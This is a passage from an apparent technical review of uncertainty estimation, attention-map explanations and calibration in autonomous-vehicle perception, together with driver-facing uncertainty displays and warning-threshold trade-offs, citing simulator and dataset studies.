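Most recent work on unreliable sound and video comes from fields other than driving. *UBG-Net* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that combines a voice with lip movements. It estimates the noise in each input and uses the estimates to help a Bayesian network weight the features. The principle would suit a siren detector, but an ambulance may be audible long before it is visible, whereas speech and lip movements are tightly synchronised.

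*RobustA* (2025) tested a system that detects abnormal events in videos with sound. With the picture removed, it scored 67.2% and an earlier system scored 49.5%. With the sound removed, the new system scored 72.6% and the earlier one 69.1%. The earlier system evidently depended on the picture, which is a risk for any detector trained on data in which one modality is usually enough. The test compared two complete systems, so it does not isolate the effect of an uncertainty estimate.

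Letting a model adjust its own weights in use can reduce its performance. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) examined methods that keep adapting an audio-visual model to the data it receives. When both sound and video were damaged, one method increasingly shifted attention towards the video, and the measured bias grew from 13.1 to 20.0 over 100 steps. Because each adjustment carried over to later inputs, the bias built up and performance fell. Heavy rain could cause the same problem in a car by degrading both sound and video.

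There is much less evidence from vehicles. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues cite an earlier emergency-vehicle detector by Tran and Tsai that fuses sound and vision to cope when one of them is impaired. The benefit of the placeholder in John and Dabaja's AVNet is still unknown, and it can help only when the missing input has already been identified. Greer and colleagues note that shouted warnings are largely absent from systems that learn to perceive the road. Nobody appears to have tested uncertainty-weighted fusion of microphones and cameras on a moving car, where wind and tyre noise would make the weights matter most.

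## Does an uncertainty estimate make a detector easier to understand?

Guan and colleagues also described measuring uncertainty as a step towards interpretability. Whether it makes a detector easier to interpret depends on what a person wants to know. If a car reports an ambulance with 80% confidence, an engineer might ask how high the detector's confidence is, why it reported an ambulance, or when it is likely to be wrong.

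A calibrated probability shows only how likely a detector's report is to be correct. About 80% of the reports given a probability of 80% are correct. The probability does not show whether the detector based its report on a siren, a flashing light or the shape of a white van. It also averages over conditions, so it would not reveal that the detector is much worse at night than by day.

### Is uncertainty a form of explanation?

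Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability through uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty estimation is an explanation technique because it shows a user when to trust a particular output. They propose passing uncertain cases to a human expert. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, make the more modest claim that uncertainty complements explanation. An explanation can give the reasons for an output without showing that the model had too little information to get it right. Bhatt and colleagues add that the estimate must be calibrated first, since a badly calibrated one gives people false information.

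Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), two researchers at the risk-management company DNV, take the opposite view in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, arguing that uncertainty has limited value unless people understand its basis. They trained a model to predict bankruptcy from the records of 250 companies, and it was uncertain about 52 of them. A second model, trained to predict which cases were uncertain, learned a single rule that picked out companies with an average competitiveness rating. In the data, every company with a negative rating had gone bankrupt and none with a positive rating had, but the companies with an average rating included some that had gone bankrupt and some that had not.

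The same method might show that most of a car's uncertain detections happened with low sun ahead. But it would be harder to apply here than to the bankruptcy model, which used three ratings with three possible values each. A camera image has millions of pixels, so engineers would first have to record conditions such as the sun's angle.

*Getting a CLUE* (2020) describes another way to explain uncertainty, by searching for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. For a siren detector, the result might be the same recording with less wind noise.

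The case that an uncertainty estimate does not make a detector easier to understand seems stronger if interpretability means knowing why the detector gave an output and when it will fail. A probability can be a useful warning about a single output as it happens, but it does not explain that output or identify the conditions that cause errors.

### Noise or missing knowledge?

Splitting uncertainty by source should help an engineer work out why a detector is uncertain. High aleatoric uncertainty suggests a noisy input, so a better microphone housing might help. High epistemic uncertainty suggests that the detector needs more training data. This works only if the two estimates measure different things.

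The usual formula, described earlier, compares the outputs of several networks. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the networks are confident, the formula can divide the uncertainty between noise and epistemic uncertainty only in limited ways. Suppose four of five networks give a siren probability of 100% and the fifth gives 90%. The average is 98%, which has an entropy of 0.14 bits. The formula counts the average entropy of the five outputs, 0.09 bits, as noise. It therefore attributes two-thirds of the uncertainty to noise, although four of the outputs showed no uncertainty. No other five outputs with the same average would give a larger epistemic share.

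This restriction applies only when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, where N is the number of networks. Using ten networks instead of five therefore halves the affected range but doubles the computing time.

Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters. The larger ones were better at identifying classes they had not seen in training, but the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. The aleatoric estimate often identified unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic one did, the reverse of what a reader would expect from their names. After reviewing similar results, *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, concludes that nobody can separate the two kinds exactly.

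Some designs separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty better. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between the people who labelled the data. That model measures the two separately instead of deriving both from one set of outputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) similarly found that estimates from different parts of a network overlapped less, though some correlation was unavoidable. An engineer can reasonably treat a high epistemic estimate as a reason to inspect a recording, but not as proof that more training data would help.

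### Which sensor is unreliable?

Uncertainty can also be split by sensor. The camera-lidar detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) predicts a separate uncertainty map for each sensor over a grid of the road seen from above, and gives uncertain areas less weight. An engineer could see from the maps that uncertainty about the road ahead was high for the camera but low for the lidar. That narrows the search for a cause, but does not show what in the image was misleading.

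Counting each sensor's failures is a direct way to find out when it fails. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same scenes and recorded which found each object. The table shows the results for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
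|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 71% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 10–30 m | 46% | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| 30–50 m | 30% | 8% | 27% | 35% |
| Over 50 m | 19% | 4% | 19% | 58% |

Distance explains only part of the pattern. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but 2.9% of trucks, because a small object reflects few laser pulses. Combinations of conditions can be worse than any single condition. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points on them.

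Cao and colleagues used these counts to build a reliability map, which predicts the share of objects each sensor will find at a given distance, direction and lidar point density. Engineers can inspect the map before a car uses it, whereas the weights inside a fusion network are hard to interpret. Adding the map to a widely used fusion detector and retraining it raised average precision by 1.1 points, while retraining without the map raised it by 0.3.

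The map comes close to showing when a detector will fail, but it is based on labelled errors rather than the detector's uncertainty. It covers missed objects but not false alarms. It also omits weather and lighting, so an engineer could not use it to predict failures in glare or fog.

### The Aachen prototype

In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University (2026) tried to provide uncertainty and explanations together. They extended a detector that combines lidar with six cameras by adding a predicted variance for the position, size and direction of each box, correcting the confidences after training, and displaying maps of the regions the detector had used.

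The maps come from the network's attention weights. The detector divides its input into 56,400 patches, 32,400 from the lidar and 24,000 from the cameras. For each possible object, it gives every patch a weight that sets how much the patch contributes to the next step. It does this eight times in each of six layers. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the 48 sets of weights, discard low-confidence objects, and keep the highest remaining weight for each patch. Because the detector calculates these weights anyway, the maps take little extra time. Yeong, Panduru and Walsh (2025), in *Exploring the Unseen*, a survey of sensor fusion in automated vehicles, identify the trade-off between speed and explanation as a central difficulty.

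The display also shows each sensor's share of the total attention, which is easy to misread. If the detector spread its attention evenly over all patches, the lidar would receive 57% and each camera 7%, because the lidar has more patches. A lidar share of 60% would therefore be weak evidence that the detector favored the lidar, and it would not show that the lidar was reliable.

To test the maps, the researchers checked whether detection collapsed when they masked the regions with the most attention. They removed the lidar points in those regions and replaced the camera pixels with the image's average colour. As they increased the masked share from none of the input to all of it, they measured the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and direction. They then repeated the test, starting with the regions that had the least attention.

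The figures below are areas under the resulting curves. An area of 50 means an average score of 0.50 over all levels of masking. The detector scored 0.729 with nothing masked.

| Type of map | Most important regions masked first (lower is better) | Least important regions masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |
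| Attention, highest across layers | 12.9 | 65.5 |
| Attention, average across layers | 12.2 | 65.7 |

Grad-CAM is an older method that builds a map from how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's internal features. All three attention maps did better than Grad-CAM in both tests. The attention maps differed little from each other, though the last layer alone did slightly better than the average when the most important regions were removed first.

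### Calibration and robustness in the Aachen study

Before correction, the detector's calibration error (D-ECE) was 11.6%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.6% and Platt scaling to 1.0%. Neither changed the detector's accuracy. Scaling the predicted variances reduced the calibration error of the position margins from 1.2% to 0.8%. The error for the direction a vehicle was facing fell only from 7.3% to 6.7%, so the direction margins remained much less reliable than the position margins.

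These results are good for driving conditions like those in nuScenes. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the corrections on 30% of the dataset's validation recordings and tested them on the other 70%, so both parts came from the same cities and sensors. They did not measure calibration under sensor faults. In the density-aware calibration study described earlier, also led by Beemelmanns, simulated faults tripled a lidar detector's calibration error after Platt scaling, so the 1.0% is unlikely to hold in a snowstorm.

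Platt scaling does not change the ranking of detections, so it does not help an engineer see which ones deserve more doubt, or why.

For robustness, the researchers used a different technique. During training, they sometimes hid the lidar or all the cameras so that the detector learned to work with either alone. They then tested it with ten kinds of simulated fault at three levels of severity. The robustness score is the average percentage by which a detector outperforms a reference detector, BEVFusion, under these faults. Hiding sensors during training raised this score from 0.9 to 7.2, and the detection score on undamaged data from 0.719 to 0.729.

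| Simulated fault | Ordinary training | Training with hidden sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cameras | −6.9 | 2.0 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| Fog | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned sensors | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| Excessive brightness | −4.6 | −1.1 |

The same training improved three other detectors but made two worse, including BEVFusion itself, whose score fell from 0 to −5.5, so the value of the training evidently depends on the network's design. Uncertainty estimates produced none of the gains, because the two versions of each detector differed only in whether training hid sensors. The study therefore supports the view that a detector can be robust and also report calibrated uncertainty, but not that uncertainty makes it robust.

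### From the dataset to the car

The group installed a version of the detector in a research car, but switched off the camera branch to avoid synchronising and aligning the sensors with limited training data. This version used two front-facing lidars and a coarser grid, and the group retrained and calibrated it on their own recordings. On a powerful desktop graphics card, it took 24.4 milliseconds per frame on average, and 99% of frames took no more than 28.8 milliseconds.

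A screen on the dashboard showed the detections, their uncertainty and the attention map. It also gave access to documents on the model's version, training data and known limitations. The prototype shows that a car can produce this information fast enough to use. The paper gives no accuracy, calibration or masking results from the car, so the findings about combined lidar and cameras remain untested on the road. It also reports no user study, so it is unknown whether engineers, let alone drivers, could use the screen well.

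### Do attention maps show causes?

The standard objection to attention maps comes from research on text. If attention explained an output, changing the attention should change the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the model's prediction, so very different maps could accompany the same answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) cites a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that attention can provide a faithful explanation in some cases.

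Attention maps of camera images require caution for a similar reason. Earlier layers mix information from neighbouring parts of the image before the detector calculates attention, so a high weight on one patch may reflect something beside it. Because attention weights are never negative, a map also cannot show whether a region counted for or against a detection.

Masking tests answer the objection well because they change the input and measure the effect on the output. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes this as closer to a faithful explanation than gradients alone. The Aachen results make it very likely that the highlighted regions were relevant.

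But masking can itself change a network's answer. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, deleted or blurred random pixels and found that classifiers changed their answers even when most of the picture was still visible. The cause was the unnatural image, not the loss of important evidence. With several common kinds of masking, including average-colour filling, random maps often scored about as well as real ones. Cohen and colleagues instead use an image generator to replace the highlighted region with plausible content from the classifier's second-choice class, then check whether the answer changes to that class.

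The choice of masking method can also change which map appears best. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) tested maps for a classifier of breast scans, using a score where lower is better. When they filled masked regions with black, a random map scored 0.355 and six real maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they blocked the same regions inside the network's attention calculation, the random map scored 0.512 and the best real maps scored 0.336. They recommend the second method for transformers, the type of network used in Aachen.

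The Aachen study's attention maps scored far better than random ones, even though it masked camera pixels by filling them with the average colour. The smaller gap between attention and Grad-CAM is less certain and might change with another kind of masking. Removing lidar points is probably less of a problem, since real scans also have gaps.

Random masking was also an easy baseline to beat, because much of a street scene is empty road and hiding a car will usually stop a detector from finding it. A map that simply marked every detected object might therefore score well without explaining anything. Masking the detected boxes could have checked this. The test also used one map for all the objects in a scene, so it does not show that the map for a single detection is correct. Even a correct map shows where the evidence for a detection was, but not why the detector misclassified a cyclist as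 a pedestrian.

### What engineers could do with logged uncertainty

If cars log their uncertainty estimates with the time, weather and location, engineers can search thousands of hours of driving for conditions in which uncertainty is unusually high. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that their density measure, which shows how familiar a detection is, drifted steadily away from its normal range as they made camera images brighter. A fleet's logs could reveal a similar drift when cars enter a region with stronger sunlight.

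Such a search would miss both conditions in which the detector is confidently wrong and objects it never reported. To find those, engineers need labelled recordings, as in Cao and colleagues' study, or a second sensor that detected the object.

Labelling is expensive, and uncertainty estimates can help engineers choose which recordings to label. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the usual epistemic measure has worked well for this, and for finding unfamiliar or misclassified inputs. This is the best-supported engineering use, because the estimate only has to rank recordings, and a bad ranking wastes labelling effort rather than causing an accident. Engineers would still need to label a random sample of the recordings on which the detector is confident, to find errors it does not flag.

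### Reconstructing a crash

After a crash, investigators would want to know whether the detector missed the object, reported it with low confidence, or reported it correctly but the car failed to act. Each failure would need a different repair. A log of confidences, position margins and attention over the last few seconds before the crash would help investigators determine which one occurred. An attention map of 56,400 two-byte values takes up about 113 kilobytes, so thirty seconds of maps at ten frames per second would need only about 34 megabytes.

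The log would be much more useful with the original sensor data and the exact version of the model. Investigators could then rerun the detector and mask parts of the scene to see what changed its output. They could also use slower methods, such as D-RISE, which tries many random masks and records how each affects a detection. The Aachen group left D-RISE out of its comparison because it would have taken too long, but investigators do not need results in real time.

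People could still misread the evidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so some of that agreement was understandable. When the experts then saw which parts of each image had made the model uncertain, they tended to become less confident in wrong classifications with high uncertainty, but the effect was mixed when uncertainty was low. The study was small, and its participants had more time than a driver would.

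Investigators would face the same difficulty with a detector that reported high confidence in a wrong output. A logged confidence of 95% in fog means little unless someone has checked how often outputs with that confidence are correct in fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues present auditability as a benefit of their system, but they did not test it on a recorded crash or near miss.

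## What should the car and the driver do when the detector is unsure?

When a detector estimates a 10% probability that an ambulance is present, the car may have only a second or two to respond. The best response depends on how likely the hazard is and on the consequences of each possible mistake. It also depends on the driver, who may act on a warning at once, misread it or ignore it.

### Five possible responses

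| Response | When it is a mistake | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The hazard is real | The driver gets no help and may crash or block an ambulance |
| Warn | There is no hazard | A brief distraction, and less attention to the next warning |
| Slow down | The road is clear | Lost time, and a risk that the car behind will run into this one |
| Hand back control | The driver is not ready, or the system would have coped | Several seconds of poor control |
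| Refuse to engage | Conditions are good enough | The driver does without useful help |

The in-car siren detectors described earlier only advise the driver, so they can either stay silent or give a warning. A detector of pedestrians or stopped vehicles could trigger any of the five options.

When the detector is unsure, the car can slow down without making an emergency stop. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a cruise controller that uses a deep ensemble to estimate the traffic situation and conformal prediction to put a margin around the estimate. The controller then allows for that margin when it sets the car's acceleration. For example, if the estimated gap to the car in front is 40 metres with a margin of 6, a controller like this must keep a safe distance even if the true gap is only 34. If the margin is too wide, the car mainly just leaves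 a longer gap.

Handing back control is riskier, even in a Level 2 car, where the driver has been responsible all along. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on takeovers, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 76 metres. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* describes a test with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 car. What the researchers told them about the system affected how likely they were to take five seconds or more to respond when it disengaged unexpectedly.

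A system that refuses to engage at the start of a trip in heavy snow leaves the driver driving as usual, but refusing halfway through amounts to handing back control. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) describes a perception system that can abstain when it is too uncertain to classify what it has detected. Another part of the car must then choose among the five responses without a classification.

### When is a warning worth giving?

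Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. If the car stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. If it warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F, assuming that a correct warning costs nothing and that the driver always acts on it. Warning is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_F is less than p × C_M, which rearranges to:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

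If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn whenever the probability of an ambulance is above 1/21, or 4.8%, even if there is probably no ambulance. The 25% threshold in the earlier example of a siren and an empty view would be right only if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm. With a 4.8% threshold, the car would have warned even when the probability was 9%, whether or not the system noticed the low sun.

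The threshold depends heavily on the cost ratio, which engineers have to judge. A ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 9.1%, and a ratio of 50 gives 2.0%.

With thresholds this low, small calibration errors matter. Suppose a detector outputs 3% in situations where there is really a siren 8% of the time. Because 3% is below the 4.8% threshold, the car stays silent. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, silence in 100 such situations leads to 8 misses, which are as bad as 160 false alarms. Warning every time would have caused 92 false alarms. A five-point error between 90% and 95% would change nothing, because the car would warn either way.

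D-ECE, the usual calibration measure for detectors, can miss this kind of error because it leaves out every output below a confidence threshold, customarily 0.3. All the close decisions about whether to warn fall below that threshold.

The formula also assumes that every warning makes the driver act in time. If only a share h of warnings do, the threshold rises to C_F / (C_F + h × C_M). If h is one half and the costs are the same as before, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%.

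Stronger responses need higher thresholds. Suppose a car can also brake for a pedestrian, that braking always prevents the collision, and that needless braking costs ten times as much as a needless warning. If warnings work half the time, the expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20p | Below 9.1% |
| Warn | 10p + (1 − p) | 9.1% to 47% |
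| Brake | 10(1 − p) | Above 47% |

The figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense for a car to use a much lower probability threshold for warning than for braking. A single threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two responses.

### Ten false warnings for every real one

Suppose a siren occurs in one of every 1,000 one-minute windows of driving, and a detector finds 95% of the sirens but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows. Over 100,000 windows, it detects 95 of the 100 sirens and raises 999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 1,094 warnings, or about 9%, are real.

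The driver would get a warning about every hour and a half, and ten out of eleven would be false. Better recall would hardly change this, because even if the detector found every siren, only 9% of its warnings would be real. For half of the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The example assumes an optimistic 0.6 false alarms per hour. Xu and Sankar's method produced 107 per hour on a stationary car.

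The warnings are still worth giving according to the cost formula. With a cost ratio of 20, the 95 real warnings prevent 1,900 units of harm and the 999 false ones cause 999. But this calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, however many came before it. If drivers learn to ignore the warnings, the false ones still distract them and the real ones stop helping. If fewer than 53% of the real warnings have any effect, the system does more harm than it prevents.

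Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) looked for this "cry wolf" effect in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, using a moving-base simulator and 34 volunteers. The simulated car notified drivers when its confidence was low, and it sometimes drifted out of its lane. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices perfectly matched the need to take over. When the notices poorly matched that need and the reason for the drift was hard to see, drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later.

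The volunteers rated the notices useful and acceptable in every condition. People can evidently approve of a warning while paying less attention to it, so a carmaker that relied on satisfaction surveys could miss this.

In a simulator study with 20 people, *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts (2026) found that drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the car more, when its displayed confidence matched what it could actually do. Drivers may not notice a mismatch on their own. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were insensitive to a system's reliability unless they had accurate information about it, especially when its errors were false alarms.

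Some drivers switch a system off instead of ignoring it. *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, an editorial, mentions a survey in which drivers reported disengaging partial automation more often when they did not trust it. The survey was about whole driving systems and not single warnings, but drivers would probably also switch off a siren alert that was wrong ten times out of eleven.

### Faces, bars and a heartbeat

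Displaying the car's uncertainty might avoid some of these problems, because a display can show low confidence without sounding an alarm. Most experiments with such displays simulate Level 3 cars, whose drivers are allowed to do other things while the car drives, so the results may not fully apply to Level 2.

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) describes a simulator study aimed at correcting drivers' false belief that automation cannot fail. Some participants saw a schematic face that looked uncertain in unclear situations, and others did not. The face increased the time to collision, the time the car would take to hit an obstacle if nothing changed, and also raised trust.

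Helldin and others tested a display of seven bars in the instrument cluster in the same year. Participants who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer but took control faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less, and *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out that this contrasts with the result for the face. Abstract symbols may hide the source of the uncertainty, which could explain the lower trust. Lower trust is not necessarily bad, because drivers should trust a car less when it is less reliable.

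Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, ran a fuller test with 34 people. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes through varying fog while participants searched for targets on a tablet. One group saw a stylised heartbeat that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and a control group had no such display. At the end, the car asked the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

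| Average result | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first reaction | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the third is not. The display therefore seems to have helped more by preparing drivers for what to do next than by speeding up their first reaction. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked about the surrounding traffic, the heartbeat group also gave more correct answers. The heartbeat group's trust fell as the fog thickened, while the control group's trust did not change.

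The display also took up attention. Participants looked at it for about 12% of the time before the takeover request. They reported more effort and completed fewer searches than the control group, even in clear conditions. In interviews, they said they disliked having to keep checking for changes.

The heartbeat matched the fog perfectly, and the only emergency happened when the heartbeat was at its highest. A real detector can be confident and wrong, and the experiment does not show how drivers would react after a calm heartbeat had misled them.

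### Bars that did not stop people watching videos

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) compared displaying uncertainty with a more forceful measure, interrupting the driver's video. In a simulated Level 3 car, 215 people watched short documentaries on a head-up display during a 14-minute drive. One group had only the video. A second also had coloured bars beside it that grew and turned red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

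| Group | Average time looking at the video display | Of which uncertainty was low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not reduce the time people spent looking at the video. It rose slightly, which could be due to chance. The interruptions cut that time by a fifth, and by a quarter when the bars gave advance notice. Part of the drop came from having no picture to watch during an interruption. But people in both interrupted groups also looked away more while the video was playing, so the interruptions seem to have changed their habits for the rest of the drive.

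Participants rated all four versions about equally usable, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much of the videos they remembered. Gerber and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the bars had to decide for themselves whether to stop watching, while those who were interrupted did not.

The study did not include a takeover, so it does not show that the interrupted groups would have driven more safely. They were also no better at spotting the markers the researchers had added to the roadside. The researchers calculated uncertainty by averaging eighteen experts' ratings of how unstable or complex each moment of the drive was, rather than taking it from a detector.

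### Lights, reasons and early alerts

In his doctoral thesis, Kunze developed a display for peripheral vision so that drivers would not have to keep glancing at it, as they had with the heartbeat. In *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025) tested a similar idea with ambient lighting. The light was green, yellow or red depending on uncertainty, and it stayed constant, flashed or pulsed slowly like breathing. Half of the 54 participants also saw a short reason when the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". In the most dangerous scenarios, participants had three seconds to take over.

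The light's rhythm did not significantly affect takeover performance or the share of time drivers spent looking at the road, but flashing and breathing lights increased workload. The experiment had no group without a light, so it cannot show whether the light itself helped. Huang and colleagues still recommend a breathing light where safety is the priority, partly because it raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal. That is a weak reason to accept the extra workload, since driving did not significantly improve.

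The written reasons had mixed effects. Drivers who saw them took over faster and kept a longer time to collision, but they held their lane less steadily and rated the car less useful and less acceptable. The text appeared with the red light, before the takeover alert, and some drivers intervened before the alert, so the benefit may have come partly from the extra warning time rather than the explanation. In *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study with 64 people, an explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time.

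Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, showed 60 people simulated drives online, with or without a simple preparatory alert before the request to take over. With the alert, participants felt better prepared and understood the reason for the request better, but found switching from another task only modestly easier. These ratings came from people at a computer and may not predict how the same people would steer.

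Several recent studies measured trust, but trust is difficult to interpret. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, as if they were passengers. Overlays showed what the car had detected and whether it expected pedestrians to cross, even when it was wrong. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days. Jansen and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Peintner and others in which bars and percentages lowered trust.

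Drivers can become complacent if their trust in the car grows but its reliability does not. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people with higher trust in the automation paid less attention to monitoring it. An uncertainty display that mainly reassures drivers could therefore make a Level 2 car less safe.

Confidence information can also have no effect. In the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Showing them the automation's confidence did not improve their accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although information about the basis of the advice did improve accuracy. The paper suggests that confidence might matter more when people are busy with another task and have less time to check the advice. Driving is closer to those conditions than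 the experiment was, so the result is only a reason for caution about showing confidence to drivers.

### One broader label on the windscreen

A driver who sees "car or truck" beside a shape in the fog has to read and interpret the label. Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2024) propose a simpler display in *AR-CP*. Their system takes a conformal set of candidate labels, finds the narrowest category that covers them all, and uses augmented reality to draw a model of that category over the object on the windscreen. A set of {car, truck} becomes "four-wheeler", and {pedestrian, cyclist} becomes "human". To limit clutter, the system draws models only for objects whose sets exceed a chosen size.

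The broader label keeps the conformal guarantee because whenever the set contains the true class, the category does too. But the label can be too broad to be useful, since the top category, "thing", covers every class. The system puts bicycles under vehicles and cyclists under humans, so if the set contains both, someone on a bike would be labelled a "thing".

Doula and colleagues first tested the labels on ROAD, a collection of 22 driving videos with 11 classes of road user and other objects. With an ordinary scoring method and a 10% error rate, sets averaged 6.03 labels. AR-CP replaces each set with one label, so its average is 1.00 by definition, though the paper presents this as an improvement on existing methods. A set of six labels will often include both humans and vehicles, and the only label that covers both is "thing". The paper does not report how often AR-CP gave that label.

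A newer scoring method already gave sets that averaged 1.22 labels and contained the right one 97% of the time. Replacing sets that small with a broader label would simplify the output very little.

In the second test, 15 people aged 18 to 34 wore virtual-reality headsets and watched scenes of snow, heavy rain and darkness. They counted the cars, trucks, cyclists or pedestrians that appeared, then filled in questionnaires about mental load and situation awareness.

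| Display | Identification score | Mental load | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 15.91 | 2.10 |
| Box listing every candidate label | 8.62 | 14.20 | 4.40 |
| AR-CP | 10.26 | 12.42 | 5.37 |

AR-CP did best on all three measures, but no condition matched an ordinary display, which would show only the detector's most likely label. The gain over no display could therefore come just from highlighting objects that were hard to see, and the gain over the full list could come from replacing words with a picture rather than from using a broader label.

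The experiment did not measure braking, takeovers or where people looked. The questionnaire included questions about trust, but the paper does not report the answers. The claim that AR-CP contributes to safer driving therefore goes well beyond the evidence, which shows only that a few young people counted objects in bad weather more accurately with its help.

### Show the uncertainty, or act on it?

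The argument for showing uncertainty to drivers is that a Level 2 driver is responsible for noticing whatever the car misses, and knowing that fog has weakened the detector should help. Kunze and colleagues' results support this for a condition that changes over minutes, which gives drivers time to adapt.

The opposing view is that the car should act on its uncertainty and give the driver only a clear instruction. This is more convincing when time is short. Xu and Sankar's average warning of 1.7 seconds is shorter than the average takeover time, and too short for a driver to weigh up a probability. A percentage could also mislead. Under the assumptions used above, an 8% chance of an ambulance justifies a warning, but a driver who saw "8%" would reasonably conclude that nothing was coming.

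Gerber and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison between displaying uncertainty and acting on it, and it favours acting. The bars informed people but didn't change what they did, whereas an interruption with a two-word instruction got them to look up. The evidence as a whole supports having the car use uncertainty to set its following distance and decide when to warn, and tell the driver what to do, with a brief reason if there is time. A continuous display makes sense only for slow changes such as thickening fog. An instruction must still come early enough to be useful, and US investigators have examined late warnings in Tesla cars.

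Both approaches fail if the detector is confidently wrong, because there is no uncertainty to show or act on. Showing what the car has detected might help, since a driver could notice that an ambulance was missing from the display. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested augmented-reality displays in a simulator with 48 people whose cars failed without any alert. Its statistical model suggests that the displays affected takeovers indirectly, by improving drivers' awareness of the situation.

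In *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), sharing the car's view of its surroundings made drivers switch off the automation less often without slowing their takeovers. Switching off less often is an improvement only if the automation could handle the situations in which drivers left it on. Dikmen's earlier thesis found that augmented-reality cues about what a car could sense helped drivers adjust their trust but brought no major safety benefit.

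## What has happened when cars on sale had to judge their own perception?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system despite its name, so the driver remains responsible. It perceives the road only through cameras. Its software includes what NHTSA calls a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether FSD can handle such conditions. Most of the evidence so far has come from datasets, simulators and prototypes. This case concerns ordinary drivers on public roads, although it was not designed as an experiment.

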